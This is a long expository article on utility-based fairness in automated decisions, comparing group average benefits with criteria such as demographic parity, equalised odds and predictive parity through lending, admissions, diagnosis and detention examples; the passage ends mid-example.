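# Utility-based fairness in classification: measuring how evenly benefits are spread across groups

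## How can two groups face equal error rates and unequal benefits?

Utility-based fairness is a way of judging automated decisions by how much they help or harm the people affected. It is part of algorithmic fairness, which studies unequal treatment by computer systems that help decide who gets a loan, a medical treatment or a job interview. Most methods in the field compare how often a system decides in favour of each social group, such as women and men, and how often it makes mistakes about them. Utility-based fairness also involves giving each decision a number for its worth to the person affected, called the benefit or utility, and then comparing the groups' average benefits.

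Comparing rates is the older practice. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions conflict. The dispute resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both findings concern the accuracy of predictions, not how a high-risk label affected defendants, for example in months of detention.

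### A bank, its applicants and its errors

In the usual example, lending, the bank is the decision maker, which uses the system and has its own aims, chiefly profit. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank decides about. The decision D is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The bank must choose D before it knows Y. Wilms and Heitz (2026) set up the problem this way in *Fairness vs Performance* and assume that a bank that knew Y would lend to everyone with Y = 1 and no one else.

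Because the bank doesn't know who will repay, it relies on a classifier, a program trained on records of past loans. The classifier uses information such as income and credit history to estimate the probability p that an applicant will repay. In the simplest arrangement, the bank approves everyone whose p is above a cutoff. Some of the people it approves will still default, and some of those it rejects would have repaid.

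A table of four counts, the confusion matrix, sorts applicants by decision and outcome. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 applicants each, that 50 in each group would repay, and that the bank's decisions come out the same in both:

| Each group | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | 40 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Rejected (D = 0) | 10 false negatives | 40 true negatives |

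The bank approves 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay, so the true positive rate is 0.8. It also approves 10 of the 50 who would default, so the false positive rate is 0.2. Groups A and B have the same table, so all their error rates are equal.

Real lenders cannot fill in the bottom row, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024, *When fairness metrics fail*). A true positive rate for lending therefore depends on an estimate of how many rejected applicants would have defaulted.

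### The standard criteria

Four conditions on the confusion matrix appear throughout the literature. Below, the attribute A records a person's group, and its two values are group A and group B.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | P(D = 1 \| A) |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | P(D = 1 \| Y = 1, A) |
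| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | P(D = 1 \| Y = 1, A) and P(D = 1 \| Y = 0, A) |
| Predictive parity | Share of repayers among the approved | P(Y = 1 \| D = 1, A) |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving likely repayers in one group and likely defaulters in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And where the groups default at different rates, demographic parity forbids a perfect classifier, one that approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. Equalised odds permits the perfect classifier. Equal opportunity relaxes equalised odds by setting no condition on how the bank treats people who would default.

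Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the groups' repayment rates (their base rates) differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three notions behind demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

The theorem is about exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to meeting the conflicting criteria at the same time, once the researchers allowed small differences.

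### The same errors at different prices

The bank in the table doesn't face this conflict, because half of each group would repay. All four criteria hold exactly. The bank approves 50% of each group, its true and false positive rates are the same for both groups, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay.

Now put a value on the results. A repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a rejection 0. A default is worth -1 to a borrower in group A and -3 to a borrower in group B, where people have no savings to fall back on. Averaged over all 100 applicants, the benefits are:

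- Group A: (40 × 1 + 10 × (-1)) / 100 = 0.30
- Group B: (40 × 1 + 10 × (-3)) / 100 = 0.10

The benefit gap, which is the absolute difference between the two averages, is 0.20. Group A's average benefit is three times the other group's, even though the bank made identical decisions for both.

The sizes of these values are invented, but their signs follow an established lending model by Liu and colleagues, described in *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022). In that model, a borrower gains from a loan she repays and loses from one on which she defaults, for example through a worse credit score. The idea that the same error can hurt some people more than others is also old in economics. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, starts from the decreasing marginal utility of wealth, which means that an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has many. Refusing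 a loan to a qualified applicant therefore hurts the applicant more if they are poor than if they are rich, so equal false negative rates leave the poorer group with more of the harm.

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *First-See-Then-Design*: applicants from under-resourced groups often have fewer alternatives when a lender or employer turns them down. The bank example leaves out this harm because it values every rejection at 0. If each of the 10 rejected repayers in group B lost 1 instead, the group's average would drop from 0.10 to 0.

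Approved applicants can also receive different amounts. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, imagine two groups that are alike except that one asks for twice as much credit. Equal approval rates then leave the other group with far less credit in total. In their simulation, one group asked for $50,000 more per loan and had the same chance of approval. After they adjusted the classifier to satisfy equalised odds, the groups' average funding still differed by $25,384, slightly more than before the adjustment.

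They call such a result intuitively unfair. That seems right if the people who requested smaller loans had learned not to ask for more, but much less clear if they simply wanted smaller loans and got them.

### The same prices and fewer repayers

One might suspect that the whole difficulty comes from the -3, a number that a critic can always dispute. So let everyone in both groups value the outcomes alike, at +1, 0 and -1, and change only the repayment rate. Group A stays as it was. In group B, 25 of the 100 applicants would repay, and the bank keeps its true positive rate at 0.8 and its false positive rate at 0.2:

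| Group B | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 15 |
| Rejected | 5 | 60 |

Equalised odds holds, but group B's average benefit is (20 - 15) / 100 = 0.05, compared with 0.30 in group A. The gap of 0.25 is wider than when defaults cost group B three times as much.

If a share r of a group's applicants would repay, the group's average benefit is 0.8 × r - 0.2 × (1 - r), which simplifies to r - 0.2. With the error rates fixed, the benefit rises one for one with the repayment rate. In a group where fewer than one applicant in five would repay, lending at these error rates would do more harm than good. For any other pair of error rates, the gap in average benefit between two groups equals the difference in their repayment rates multiplied by the sum of the true and false positive rates, so groups with different repayment rates benefit equally only if the bank lends to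 nobody.

Fadina and Schmidt prove that two groups have equal average benefits if they have the same proportion of people in every cell of the confusion matrix and the same benefit values apply to both. Equalised odds guarantees these equal proportions only when the groups' base rates are also equal. They note that base rates are beyond control and will often differ.

Their mortgage example has the same structure with larger numbers. A lender accepts 80% of applicants in each group, and 95% of those accepted in the first group repay, compared with 90% in the second. They value a repaid mortgage at 310,000, a default at 160,000 and a refusal at 190,000, so a borrower who defaults is worse off than one who was refused. Demographic parity holds, but the average applicant in the second group is 6,000 worse off than the average applicant in the first.

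Could the bank escape by meeting a different set of criteria? In the second version of the example it approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and the share of repayers among the approved is 80% in A and 57% in B. Demographic parity and predictive parity have both failed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties these quantities together. With PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of repayers among the approved, it reads:

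false positive rate = r / (1 - r) × (1 - PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

If the true positive rate and the PPV are both 0.8 in each group, the false positive rate is 0.2 in group A, where r = 0.5, and about 0.07 in group B, where r = 0.25. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore hold together, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms, but the false positive rates are then unequal. The bank would have to approve only 5 of the 75 people in group B who would default, which requires a classifier that separates defaulters from repayers much better than the present one does. Group B's average benefit would rise to 0.15, still half of group A's.

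Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. Their hypothetical lender has 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid a mortgage on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did. It meets both criteria by selecting 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group, so selection doesn't depend on repayment. If each selected repayer counts as +1 and each selected non-repayer as -1, the experienced workers average -0.10 and the young workers -0.24. The young workers lose more than twice as much per person, even though both criteria hold exactly.

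Error rates are also a poor guide to a group's welfare. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls it a misconception that the false positive rate is a reasonable proxy for a group's well-being. In pretrial detention, the paper's setting, a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have reoffended. If more low-risk defendants enter the group and all go free, the rate falls because its denominator has grown, even though the same people are still in jail.

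### The choices behind a benefit comparison

Every gap above depends on judgements made before any calculation. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) separates them into how to measure benefit, which groups to compare, which features give some people a stronger claim to benefit than others, and which pattern makes a distribution just. The groups and the claims together determine who is compared with whom, so they can be treated as one choice, leaving three in all.

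Whether the first version of the bank example has a problem depends on what counts as a benefit. If a default is valued at -1 for everybody, the gap of 0.20 disappears. The standard criteria also involve this choice, because, as Wilms and Heitz observe, these criteria implicitly treat a favourable decision as equally good for people with either outcome. Their counterexample is a treatment with severe side effects, which helps patients who have the disease and harms those who do not.

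The choice of whom to compare matters just as much in the second version. Suppose that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan. Would-be repayers average 0.8 in both groups, so the gap of 0.25 disappears, because it came entirely from the groups' different proportions of repayers and defaulters. Whether a bank may ignore that difference is a moral question, and the answer may depend on why group B has fewer repayers. In the first version, the same restriction also yields 0.8 in both groups, but it hides a gap between would-be defaulters, who average -0.2 in group A and -0.6 in group B.

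People can also disagree about which distribution is fair. With the values and error rates of the second version, the bank could close the gap between all applicants by refusing everyone. Group A's benefit would fall from 0.30 to 0, and group B's from 0.05 to 0. Someone who cares only about equality would have to call this an improvement, while someone who cares most about the worse-off group would prefer that the bank keep lending.

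## How is the benefit of a decision put into numbers?

A benefit function assigns a benefit to each decision. The bank example used a simple one, but researchers also use simpler and much more complex ones. The choice of function determines which differences between people can show up in a benefit comparison.

### From one value to four

The simplest function gives every approval the value 1 and every refusal the value 0, so a group's average benefit is its approval rate. This function gives a loan that pays for a house the same value as a loan that ends in default. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that much of the fairness literature treats benefit in this yes-or-no way, but the paper itself switches to continuous values.

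The utility matrix can, because it has a separate value w_dy for each pair of decision d and outcome y. For a loan, w_11 is the value of approval to someone who would repay and w_10 its value to someone who would default. The values of refusal to the same two people are w_01 and w_00. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, the benefit to an applicant who repays with probability p is an expected value:

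- if the bank approves: p × w_11 + (1 - p) × w_10
- if the bank refuses: p × w_01 + (1 - p) × w_00

Where approval helps repayers and harms defaulters, the two lines cross at a break-even probability, above which the applicant is better off with the loan:

p* = (w_00 - w_10) / (w_11 - w_01 - w_10 + w_00)

With the bank's values of +1, 0 and -1, p* is 0.5. Baumann and colleagues get the same figure for an invented cancer drug. They measure benefit in disability-adjusted life years, where 1 is the loss of a year in full health. A patient whom the drug cures without side effects loses 0, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a patient who suffers the side effects loses 0.8. Counted as benefits, none of these values is positive, but the drug still helps anyone whose chance of avoiding side effects is above one half, because only the difference between treatment and no treatment matters to the patient's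 choice.

Fadina and Schmidt measure the benefit of college admission in money. They value a completed degree at 170,000, dropping out with student debt at -60,000 and rejection at 0, so admission has a positive expected value for an applicant whose chance of finishing is above 26%. They concede that rejection may not be worth the same to everyone, since an applicant who could have finished a degree would probably also do well in another career. If rejection were worth 50,000 to applicants who would have finished and still 0 to the others, the break-even chance would rise to 33%.

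The fourth value, the debt from dropping out, can matter as much as the first. In the example, the college admits 80% of each group, and 90% of the admitted students in the first group finish, compared with 70% in the second. If dropping out costs nothing, the groups' average benefits differ by 27,200. With the debt included, the gap is 36,800. Even if the college admitted everyone in the second group, 3,400 of the smaller gap would remain.

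These are averages per person rather than totals because groups can differ greatly in size (*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, 2025).

### Values that depend on the person

Using a single matrix means assuming that a given result is worth the same to everyone. The first version of the bank example instead gave each group its own matrix, with a default valued at -1 in group A and -3 in group B. Fadina and Schmidt use one matrix and call its entries benchmark valuations. They warn that using individual values would require more data and further assumptions about how to obtain those values, and that some of their theorems may fail if the average values differ between groups.

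Group matrices are also crude. If defaults hurt group B more because its members usually have no savings, then a member of group B with savings should not get -3, and a member of group A without savings should not get -1. Making the value depend directly on savings is more accurate. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) takes this approach with a welfare function that includes personal attributes, such as an applicant's family income in university admissions.

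The benefit can also depend on the terms of the decision. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) let the value of a loan depend on its size, interest rate, duration and payment schedule. Suppose two people each borrow 10,000 for a project that earns 1,000 a year. The one who pays 5% interest keeps 500 a year, and the one who pays 8% keeps 200, although both receive and repay a loan. If u(x, a, y) is the value of approval to a person with features x, group a and outcome y, and refusal counts as 0, the expected benefit of approval is p × u(x, a, 1) + (1 - p) × u(x, a, 0). This is the same formula as before, except that the values now vary from person to person.

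How benefit is measured also depends on the classifier's purpose. Pichler and colleagues use a "happiness function" that may draw on any feature, and they point out that a program that estimates income needs a different function for a lender than for a tax office.

Money is a convenient unit, but it leaves out the decreasing marginal utility of wealth. Economists often model such diminishing returns with a logarithm, which makes each doubling of wealth worth the same. Take a loan that earns the borrower 10,000 if all goes well and costs 5,000 in a default. In money, the break-even probability is one third for everyone. If benefit is instead the change in the base-2 logarithm of savings, it depends on what the borrower had to begin with:

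| Savings before the loan | Value if repaid | Value if in default | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +1.00 | -1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | +0.14 | -0.07 | 0.35 |

The poorer borrower gains about seven times as much from success and loses more than thirteen times as much from failure. A lender who approves both at p = 0.4 therefore benefits the richer one and harms the poorer one, on average. Diminishing returns are thus an argument for lending to poor applicants only if they are likely to repay. Fadina and Schmidt mention that their framework could take wealth into account in this way, but leave it for future work.

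### Accuracy as the thing people want

Sometimes people want a correct prediction more than a favourable one. For example, patients want the right diagnosis whether they have a harmless mole or skin cancer. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, treat accuracy in such cases as a scarce good. No classifier is right about everyone, so whoever chooses the classifier also chooses who gets the correct predictions.

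Ordinary training maximises the share of correct predictions, so it treats every correct prediction as equally valuable. In the utility matrix, this means w_11 = w_00 = 1 and w_10 = w_01 = 0. Rosenfeld and Xu instead multiply each correct prediction by v, its value to the person concerned, and maximise the average.

Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 to each of 100 people in group A and 3 to each of 100 people in group B, who have a more dangerous disease. Two classifiers are available:

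| | Correct in A | Correct in B | Total correct | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 90 | 60 | 150 | 270 |
| Second classifier | 75 | 70 | 145 | 285 |

The first is more accurate, but the second does more good. In practice, as Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge, only users know their own v, and they have a reason to exaggerate it, because a higher v makes the classifier more accurate for them.

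The model fits diagnosis and recommendation better than lending or hiring, because a job applicant gains little from a correct rejection. For university admissions, Rosenfeld and Xu switch to a benefit that depends on a positive decision.

### Which changes of scale matter

Benefit values have no natural unit and often no natural zero. Baumann and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive factor, doesn't change whether the groups' average benefits are equal. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, the groups' average benefits were 280,000 and 274,000. Subtracting 190,000, the value of a refusal, from every value makes a refusal count as 0 and lowers the averages to 90,000 and 84,000, but the gap is still 6,000. Counting in thousands makes the gap 6. A gap of zero would have stayed zero after either change.

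Other comparisons depend on the choice of zero and unit. The second group's average was 98% of the first group's before the subtraction and 93% after it, so a regulator who compares ratios needs a meaningful zero. If regulators instead allow gaps up to a certain size, they must convert that limit whenever the unit changes.

One of Fadina and Schmidt's main results proves that if the groups' probabilities of the different cases differ at all, some choice of benefit values makes the benefit gap as large as one likes. This is because the values can grow without limit. Their companion result is more useful in practice. If K is the largest of three differences between the benefit values, and the corresponding probabilities differ between the groups by at most ε, the gap is at most 3 × ε × K. In the college example with debt, K is 230,000, so if the probabilities are within one percentage point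 of each other, the gap is at most 6,900.

Rescaling only one group's values, however, can change how equal the groups appear. In the second version of the bank example, group A averaged 0.30 and group B averaged 0.05. Multiplying group B's values by 6 makes the averages equal, even though the bank has not changed any decisions.

Adding a constant to one group's values can even reverse which group is worse off. In the diagnosis example, the first classifier gives group A an average benefit of 0.90 and group B 1.80, so group B appears better off. If a correct diagnosis instead counts as 0 and an error as a loss of v, everyone's benefit falls by 1 in group A and by 3 in group B. The averages become -0.10 and -1.20, which makes group B worse off. Switching to the second classifier widens the gap from 0.90 to 1.35 on the first scale but narrows it from 1.10 to 0.65 on the second. The total benefit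 rises by 15 units on both scales. The choice of zero point therefore affects which classifier is more equal, but not which has the larger total benefit.

Ben-Porat and colleagues set the benefit of every refused loan to 0 and call this a normalisation, reasoning that everybody starts from zero before borrowing. This works for comparing what the loan changes, but it hides any difference in how well off the two groups are without one.

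### Equal funding or equal shares of what people asked for

Some researchers rescale groups on purpose. Suppose that applicants in group A request 500,000 on average and applicants in group B 550,000, and that the bank approves half of each group regardless of loan size. Average funding per applicant, with refusals counted as 0, is 250,000 in group A and 275,000 in group B. To equalise funding, the bank could cut group B's approval rate to 250,000 / 550,000, or about 45.5%. It could also raise group A's to 55%. (The requests match the simulated data of Pichler and colleagues, except that smaller loans had a better chance of approval there.)

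Each group already receives 50% of the money it requested, so the benefits are equal when measured as a share of requests. Cutting group B's approval rate to 45.5% would make them unequal.

Ben-Porat and colleagues proposed a criterion of the second kind years before the happiness paper. They borrow from economics the idea of relative welfare, which divides a group's benefit by the most it could possibly receive, so that every group's maximum is 1. They count only loans to people who would repay and value each by its amount m. The benefit of an approved loan should then be:

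u = Y × m / E[Y × m | A]

The denominator is the group's average of Y × m, in which people who would default count as 0. A group's average benefit is therefore the money lent to repayers as a share of the money that repayers requested. The published formula instead divides by E[m | A], the average request of all applicants, which leaves the maximum below 1 if some of them would default. The error is clearest when all loans are the same size, because the criterion should then reduce to equal opportunity. In the second version of the bank example, where the bank approves 80% of repayers in each group, the corrected formula gives 0.8 for both groups, but the published one gives 0.4 and 0.2.

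Whether to divide the amount lent by the amount requested depends on why requests differ between groups. If houses cost more where group B lives, its larger loans buy the same houses, and granting both groups the same share of their requests seems fair. If group B is richer and wants bigger houses, equal shares would entitle it to more money because it wants more expensive things. Equal shares would also reward a group for inflating its requests.

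### Can one person's benefit be compared with another's?

Measuring a benefit gap requires putting different people's benefits on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theory of collective choice rules this out. In his framework, we can say that a person prefers one option to another, but it is meaningless to say that one person gains more from a change than someone else does. If that is right, each person's benefit values can be rescaled separately, so the factor of 6 that closed the bank's gap is as legitimate as a factor of 1, and the gap is not a meaningful measure.

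One reply is that this position leaves very little information for making collective decisions. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can combine people's separate rankings into a collective ranking and also meet a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) note in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not solve the problem if well-being still cannot be compared between people. They consider richer information about well-being the most promising solution.

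That makes comparisons between people useful, but it doesn't make them true, and they aren't strictly necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a way around Arrow's theorem that requires only knowing whether each person's utility is above or below a fixed zero. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the claim that comparisons are necessary is false when read narrowly, but defends a broader version of it.

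Blandin and Kash compare the share of each group whose welfare W reaches a threshold τ, or P(W ≥ τ | A), rather than the group's average welfare. Calculating this share requires knowing only whether each person's result is good enough, not by how much. Their stated reason for using a threshold is that it separates the effect of a decision from the question of what is acceptable, since an acceptable income, for instance, varies from place to place. However, the measure treats a person just below the threshold the same as one far below it.

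Another reply is that the objection depends on what benefit means. Pleasure is hard to compare between people because only the person can feel it. If benefit is the satisfaction of desires, one could set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, but then someone content with cheap food scores the same as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Relative welfare has this problem for groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons of resources are less problematic morally. Most of the functions above are closer to comparisons of resources, since they count money or years of healthy life. Fadina and Schmidt add that their values are common benchmarks for assessing groups and don't imply that every individual experiences a result in the same way.

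### Equality of what?

Counting resources also has a weakness, because the same resources do different amounts of good to different people. Sen (1979) argues this in *Equality of What?*, pointing out that needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. He criticises the philosopher John Rawls for measuring advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income. A disabled person with an average income has no shortage of these goods, so on Rawls's measure the disability gives them no claim to more.

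Measuring utility does not settle the matter either. In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much utility as another person from any given income. Suppose they have 100 to divide, and that utility is the square root of income for one and half the square root for the other. The right division depends heavily on the aim:

| Aim | Disabled person's income | Other person's income |
|---|---|---|
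| Largest total utility | 20 | 80 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 |

Maximising total utility takes money from a disabled person who already gets less out of it. Equalising utility gives that person more, but Sen objects that this help would stop if they were cheerful by temperament and felt no worse off than anyone else, even though they would still need help getting around.

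Sen therefore proposes to equalise basic capabilities, what people are actually able to do, such as move about, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community. For a loan, the relevant fact would be what the borrower can do with the money. Baumann and colleagues cite Sen's work as a reason to give groups different utility matrices. Using capabilities still requires judgement because, as Sen admits, someone has to weigh them against each other, and the weights will depend on the society.

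Sen also distinguishes how much good something does a person from how much that good should count. The -3 for a default in group B could express either. If it measures what borrowers without savings lose, evidence about their lives can show that it is wrong. Such evidence cannot refute a judgment that their losses deserve more weight, and if the -3 expresses that judgment, the benefit gap partly reflects the regulator's priorities. Rosenfeld and Xu avoid mixing the two by multiplying each person's utility by a separate weight, which a social planner chooses openly.

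## Are the standard fairness criteria special cases of equal benefit?

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* observes that the standard criteria differ in what has to be equal across groups and for whom. Comparing benefits involves the same two choices, because an analyst has to pick a benefit function and decide whose benefits to average. Baumann and colleagues prove that certain choices turn equal average benefit into demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity and several other criteria. Anyone who adopts a standard criterion may therefore have already taken a position on what a decision is worth and who deserves it.

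### People with equal claims

Whom to compare depends on the claim differentiator J, a feature that separates people with different moral claims to benefit. The analyst compares E[U | J = j, A], the average benefit U among members of each group who share the value j, rather than E[U | A], the average over each whole group. Some values of J may not matter for fairness. For example, a bank that thinks only people who would repay have a claim to a loan sets J = Y and compares the groups only at Y = 1.

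*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) presents the claim differentiator as a new concept. Which feature it uses depends on the context. In some settings people with greater needs should be treated differently, and in others people who have contributed more. The paper illustrates the idea with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are just if they result from people's choices and unjust if they result from circumstances. A luck egalitarian compares people who made similar choices. A strict egalitarian uses no claim differentiator and compares everyone.

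Repayment is an awkward claim differentiator for a luck egalitarian, because it depends on both choice and circumstance. If people in group B default more often because they have no savings to fall back on, setting J = Y excuses an inequality that comes from circumstances. The bank also doesn't know Y when it decides, so it can't check anyone's claim.

People with equal claims need not receive equal benefits, because other distributions may also be just, but the standard criteria all require equality.

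### Three proofs

The proofs begin by writing the utility matrix as a single formula for one person's benefit:

U = w_11 × D × Y + w_10 × D × (1 - Y) + w_01 × (1 - D) × Y + w_00 × (1 - D) × (1 - Y)

For any person, one of the four products of D and Y is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula picks out the right value.

To get demographic parity, suppose that approval is worth g to everyone, so w_11 = w_10 = g, and refusal is worth h to everyone, so w_01 = w_00 = h. Then Y drops out of the formula, leaving U = h + (g - h) × D. Averaging over a group gives:

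E[U | A] = h + (g - h) × P(D = 1 | A)

If the two groups have equal average benefits, and g and h are the same in both groups, then h cancels and dividing by g - h leaves equal approval rates. Conversely, equal approval rates imply equal average benefits. The division requires that g and h differ. If they were the same, the decision wouldn't change anyone's benefit, and the averages would be equal whatever the bank did.

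For equal opportunity, compare only people with Y = 1. The terms that contain 1 - Y vanish, and the average becomes:

E[U | Y = 1, A] = w_01 + (w_11 - w_01) × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A)

The same cancellation leaves equal true positive rates, provided that w_11 and w_01 differ from each other and are the same in both groups. The values for would-be defaulters, w_10 and w_00, have disappeared, so they can be anything and can even differ between groups. (The paper's text at one point sets w_11 = w_01 = 1 for the true positive rate. This must be a slip, since every repayer would then have a benefit of 1 even if refused. The right values are w_11 = 1 and w_01 = 0.)

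Predictive parity comes from comparing only the approved. With D = 1, the terms for refusal vanish:

E[U | D = 1, A] = w_10 + (w_11 - w_10) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A)

Equal averages now require both groups to have the same share of repayers among their approved applicants, as long as w_11 differs from w_10 and each has the same value in both groups.

The table gives the simplest matrix for each criterion, with a dash for values that play no role:

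| Criterion | Claim differentiator | w_11 | w_10 | w_01 | w_00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional demographic parity | A legitimate feature, such as income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Y, at Y = 1 only | 1 | - | 0 | - |
| Equal false positive rates | Y, at Y = 0 only | - | 1 | - | 0 |
| Equalised odds | Y, at both values separately | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
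| Predictive parity | D, at D = 1 only | 1 | 0 | - | - |

The proofs also show that when a criterion fails, the benefit gap equals the difference between the groups' rates multiplied by the difference between the two relevant benefit values. In a lending example by Hertweck and colleagues, a repaid loan is worth +10, a default −5, the refusal of a would-be repayer −1 and the refusal of a would-be defaulter 0. If the true positive rates of two groups differ by five percentage points, the average benefits of their repayers differ by 0.05 × (10 − (−1)) = 0.55.

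In the second version of the bank example, where group B has fewer repayers, the gap depends on whom the analyst compares:

| People compared | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Would-be repayers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Would-be defaulters | -0.20 | -0.20 | 0 |
| Approved applicants | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The rows for repayers and defaulters together correspond to equalised odds, and the last row corresponds to predictive parity. The row for all applicants matches none of the standard criteria. It becomes demographic parity only if a default is valued at +1, which changes the averages to 0.50 and 0.35.

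### What a user of each criterion has to assume

Anyone who defends demographic parity as equal benefit must assume that a loan is worth as much to a person who defaults as to one who repays, and that all applicants have an equal claim to it. The proof also requires refusal to be worth the same to everyone, which it may not be. Suppose approval adds 1 to everyone's benefit, but people who would succeed are 0.5 better off than the others even when refused, perhaps because they have other offers. If half of group A and a quarter of group B would succeed, equal approval rates leave a benefit gap of 0.125 that the decisions did not cause. An analyst who counts only what approval adds would find no gap. Demographic parity therefore needs a weaker assumption if benefit means the gain from a decision instead of how well off people are after it.

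Defending equal opportunity in the same way means assuming that only people who would repay have a claim. Baumann and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to ignore what happens to defaulters. In the example by Hertweck and colleagues, the stakeholders agree that a default is worth -5 but then decide to compare only people who repay, so the -5 does not affect the fairness score. The score reaches its maximum of 10 when every repayer gets a loan, regardless of how many defaulters also get one.

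Baumann and colleagues add that equal opportunity assumes every individual benefits equally from a loan. But it is enough that repayers in both groups benefit equally on average and that individual differences are unrelated to who gets approved. If the bank approves the repayers who need loans most in one group and those who need them least in the other, the groups benefit unequally even when their true positive rates are equal.

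Equalised odds also includes defaulters, but compares them only with defaulters in the other group. It doesn't add their losses to the repayers' gains, so the bank can satisfy the criterion even though the average applicant in group B benefits only a sixth as much as the average applicant in group A.

### Dividing by the base rate

Ben-Porat and colleagues derive equal opportunity while averaging over everyone in each group. They use relative welfare, which is a group's benefit as a share of the most it could receive. When all loans are the same size, an approved applicant who repays counts as 1 divided by the group's repayment rate, and everyone else counts as 0. Each approved repayer therefore counts as 2 in group A and 4 in group B, and both groups average 0.8, their true positive rate.

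Pichler and colleagues use the same method for equalised odds. Their happiness function returns four numbers, one for each pair of decision and outcome, and divides each by the share of the person's group that has that outcome. The groups must have the same average for each of the four numbers. For example, an approved defaulter counts as 1 / 0.5 = 2 in group A and 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 in group B, and both groups average 0.2, which is their false positive rate.

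The algebra is the same as in the proof by Baumann and colleagues, because the average over part of a group is the sum over that part divided by its size:

E[U | Y = 1, A] = E[U × Y | A] / P(Y = 1 | A)

An analyst can do the division on the right by comparing only repayers or by rescaling the benefit function, but the moral explanations are quite different. Comparing only repayers gives a loan the same value in both groups and leaves defaulters with no claim. Rescaling keeps everyone in the comparison but makes a repaid loan count for twice as much in group B as in group A.

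Nothing about the borrowers in group B justifies this factor of two. Suppose ten of its would-be defaulters became would-be repayers and the bank refused all ten. The repayment rate would rise from 25% to 35%, and the benefit assigned to each approved repayer would fall from 4 to about 2.9, even though nothing had changed for the approved repayers. The rescaled benefit makes sense as a share, but it poorly measures how much good a loan does.

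### Meeting a criterion by detaining people

So far, the decision has had no effect on Y. An applicant who would repay a loan is a would-be repayer whether or not the bank lends. In criminal justice, a decision can change the outcome, and this creates a loophole in equal opportunity. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, explain it with an example from Imai and Jiang. A judge releases a person (D = 1) or detains them (D = 0), and Y = 1 means that the person does not reoffend. There are four types of people:

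| Type | If detained | If released |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not reoffend | Does not reoffend |
| Backlash | Reoffends | Does not reoffend |
| Preventable | Does not reoffend | Reoffends |
| Dangerous | Reoffends | Reoffends |

Equal opportunity, calculated from the records, compares release rates among people who did not reoffend. If the judge detains someone of the backlash type, that person later reoffends and drops out of the comparison, and the records contain no evidence that they would have stayed out of trouble if released. The prediction that they would reoffend is self-fulfilling, because it came true only when the judge acted on it.

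In an extreme case, groups A and B each contain 100 safe people and 100 of the backlash type. The judge releases everyone in group A but only the safe people in group B. All 200 people in group A stay out of trouble, but only the 100 safe people in group B do. The release rate among non-reoffenders is therefore 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds even though the judge has detained half of group B for no good reason.

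The numbers in the worked example by Blandin and Kash are less extreme. The judge decides about 500 people in each group:
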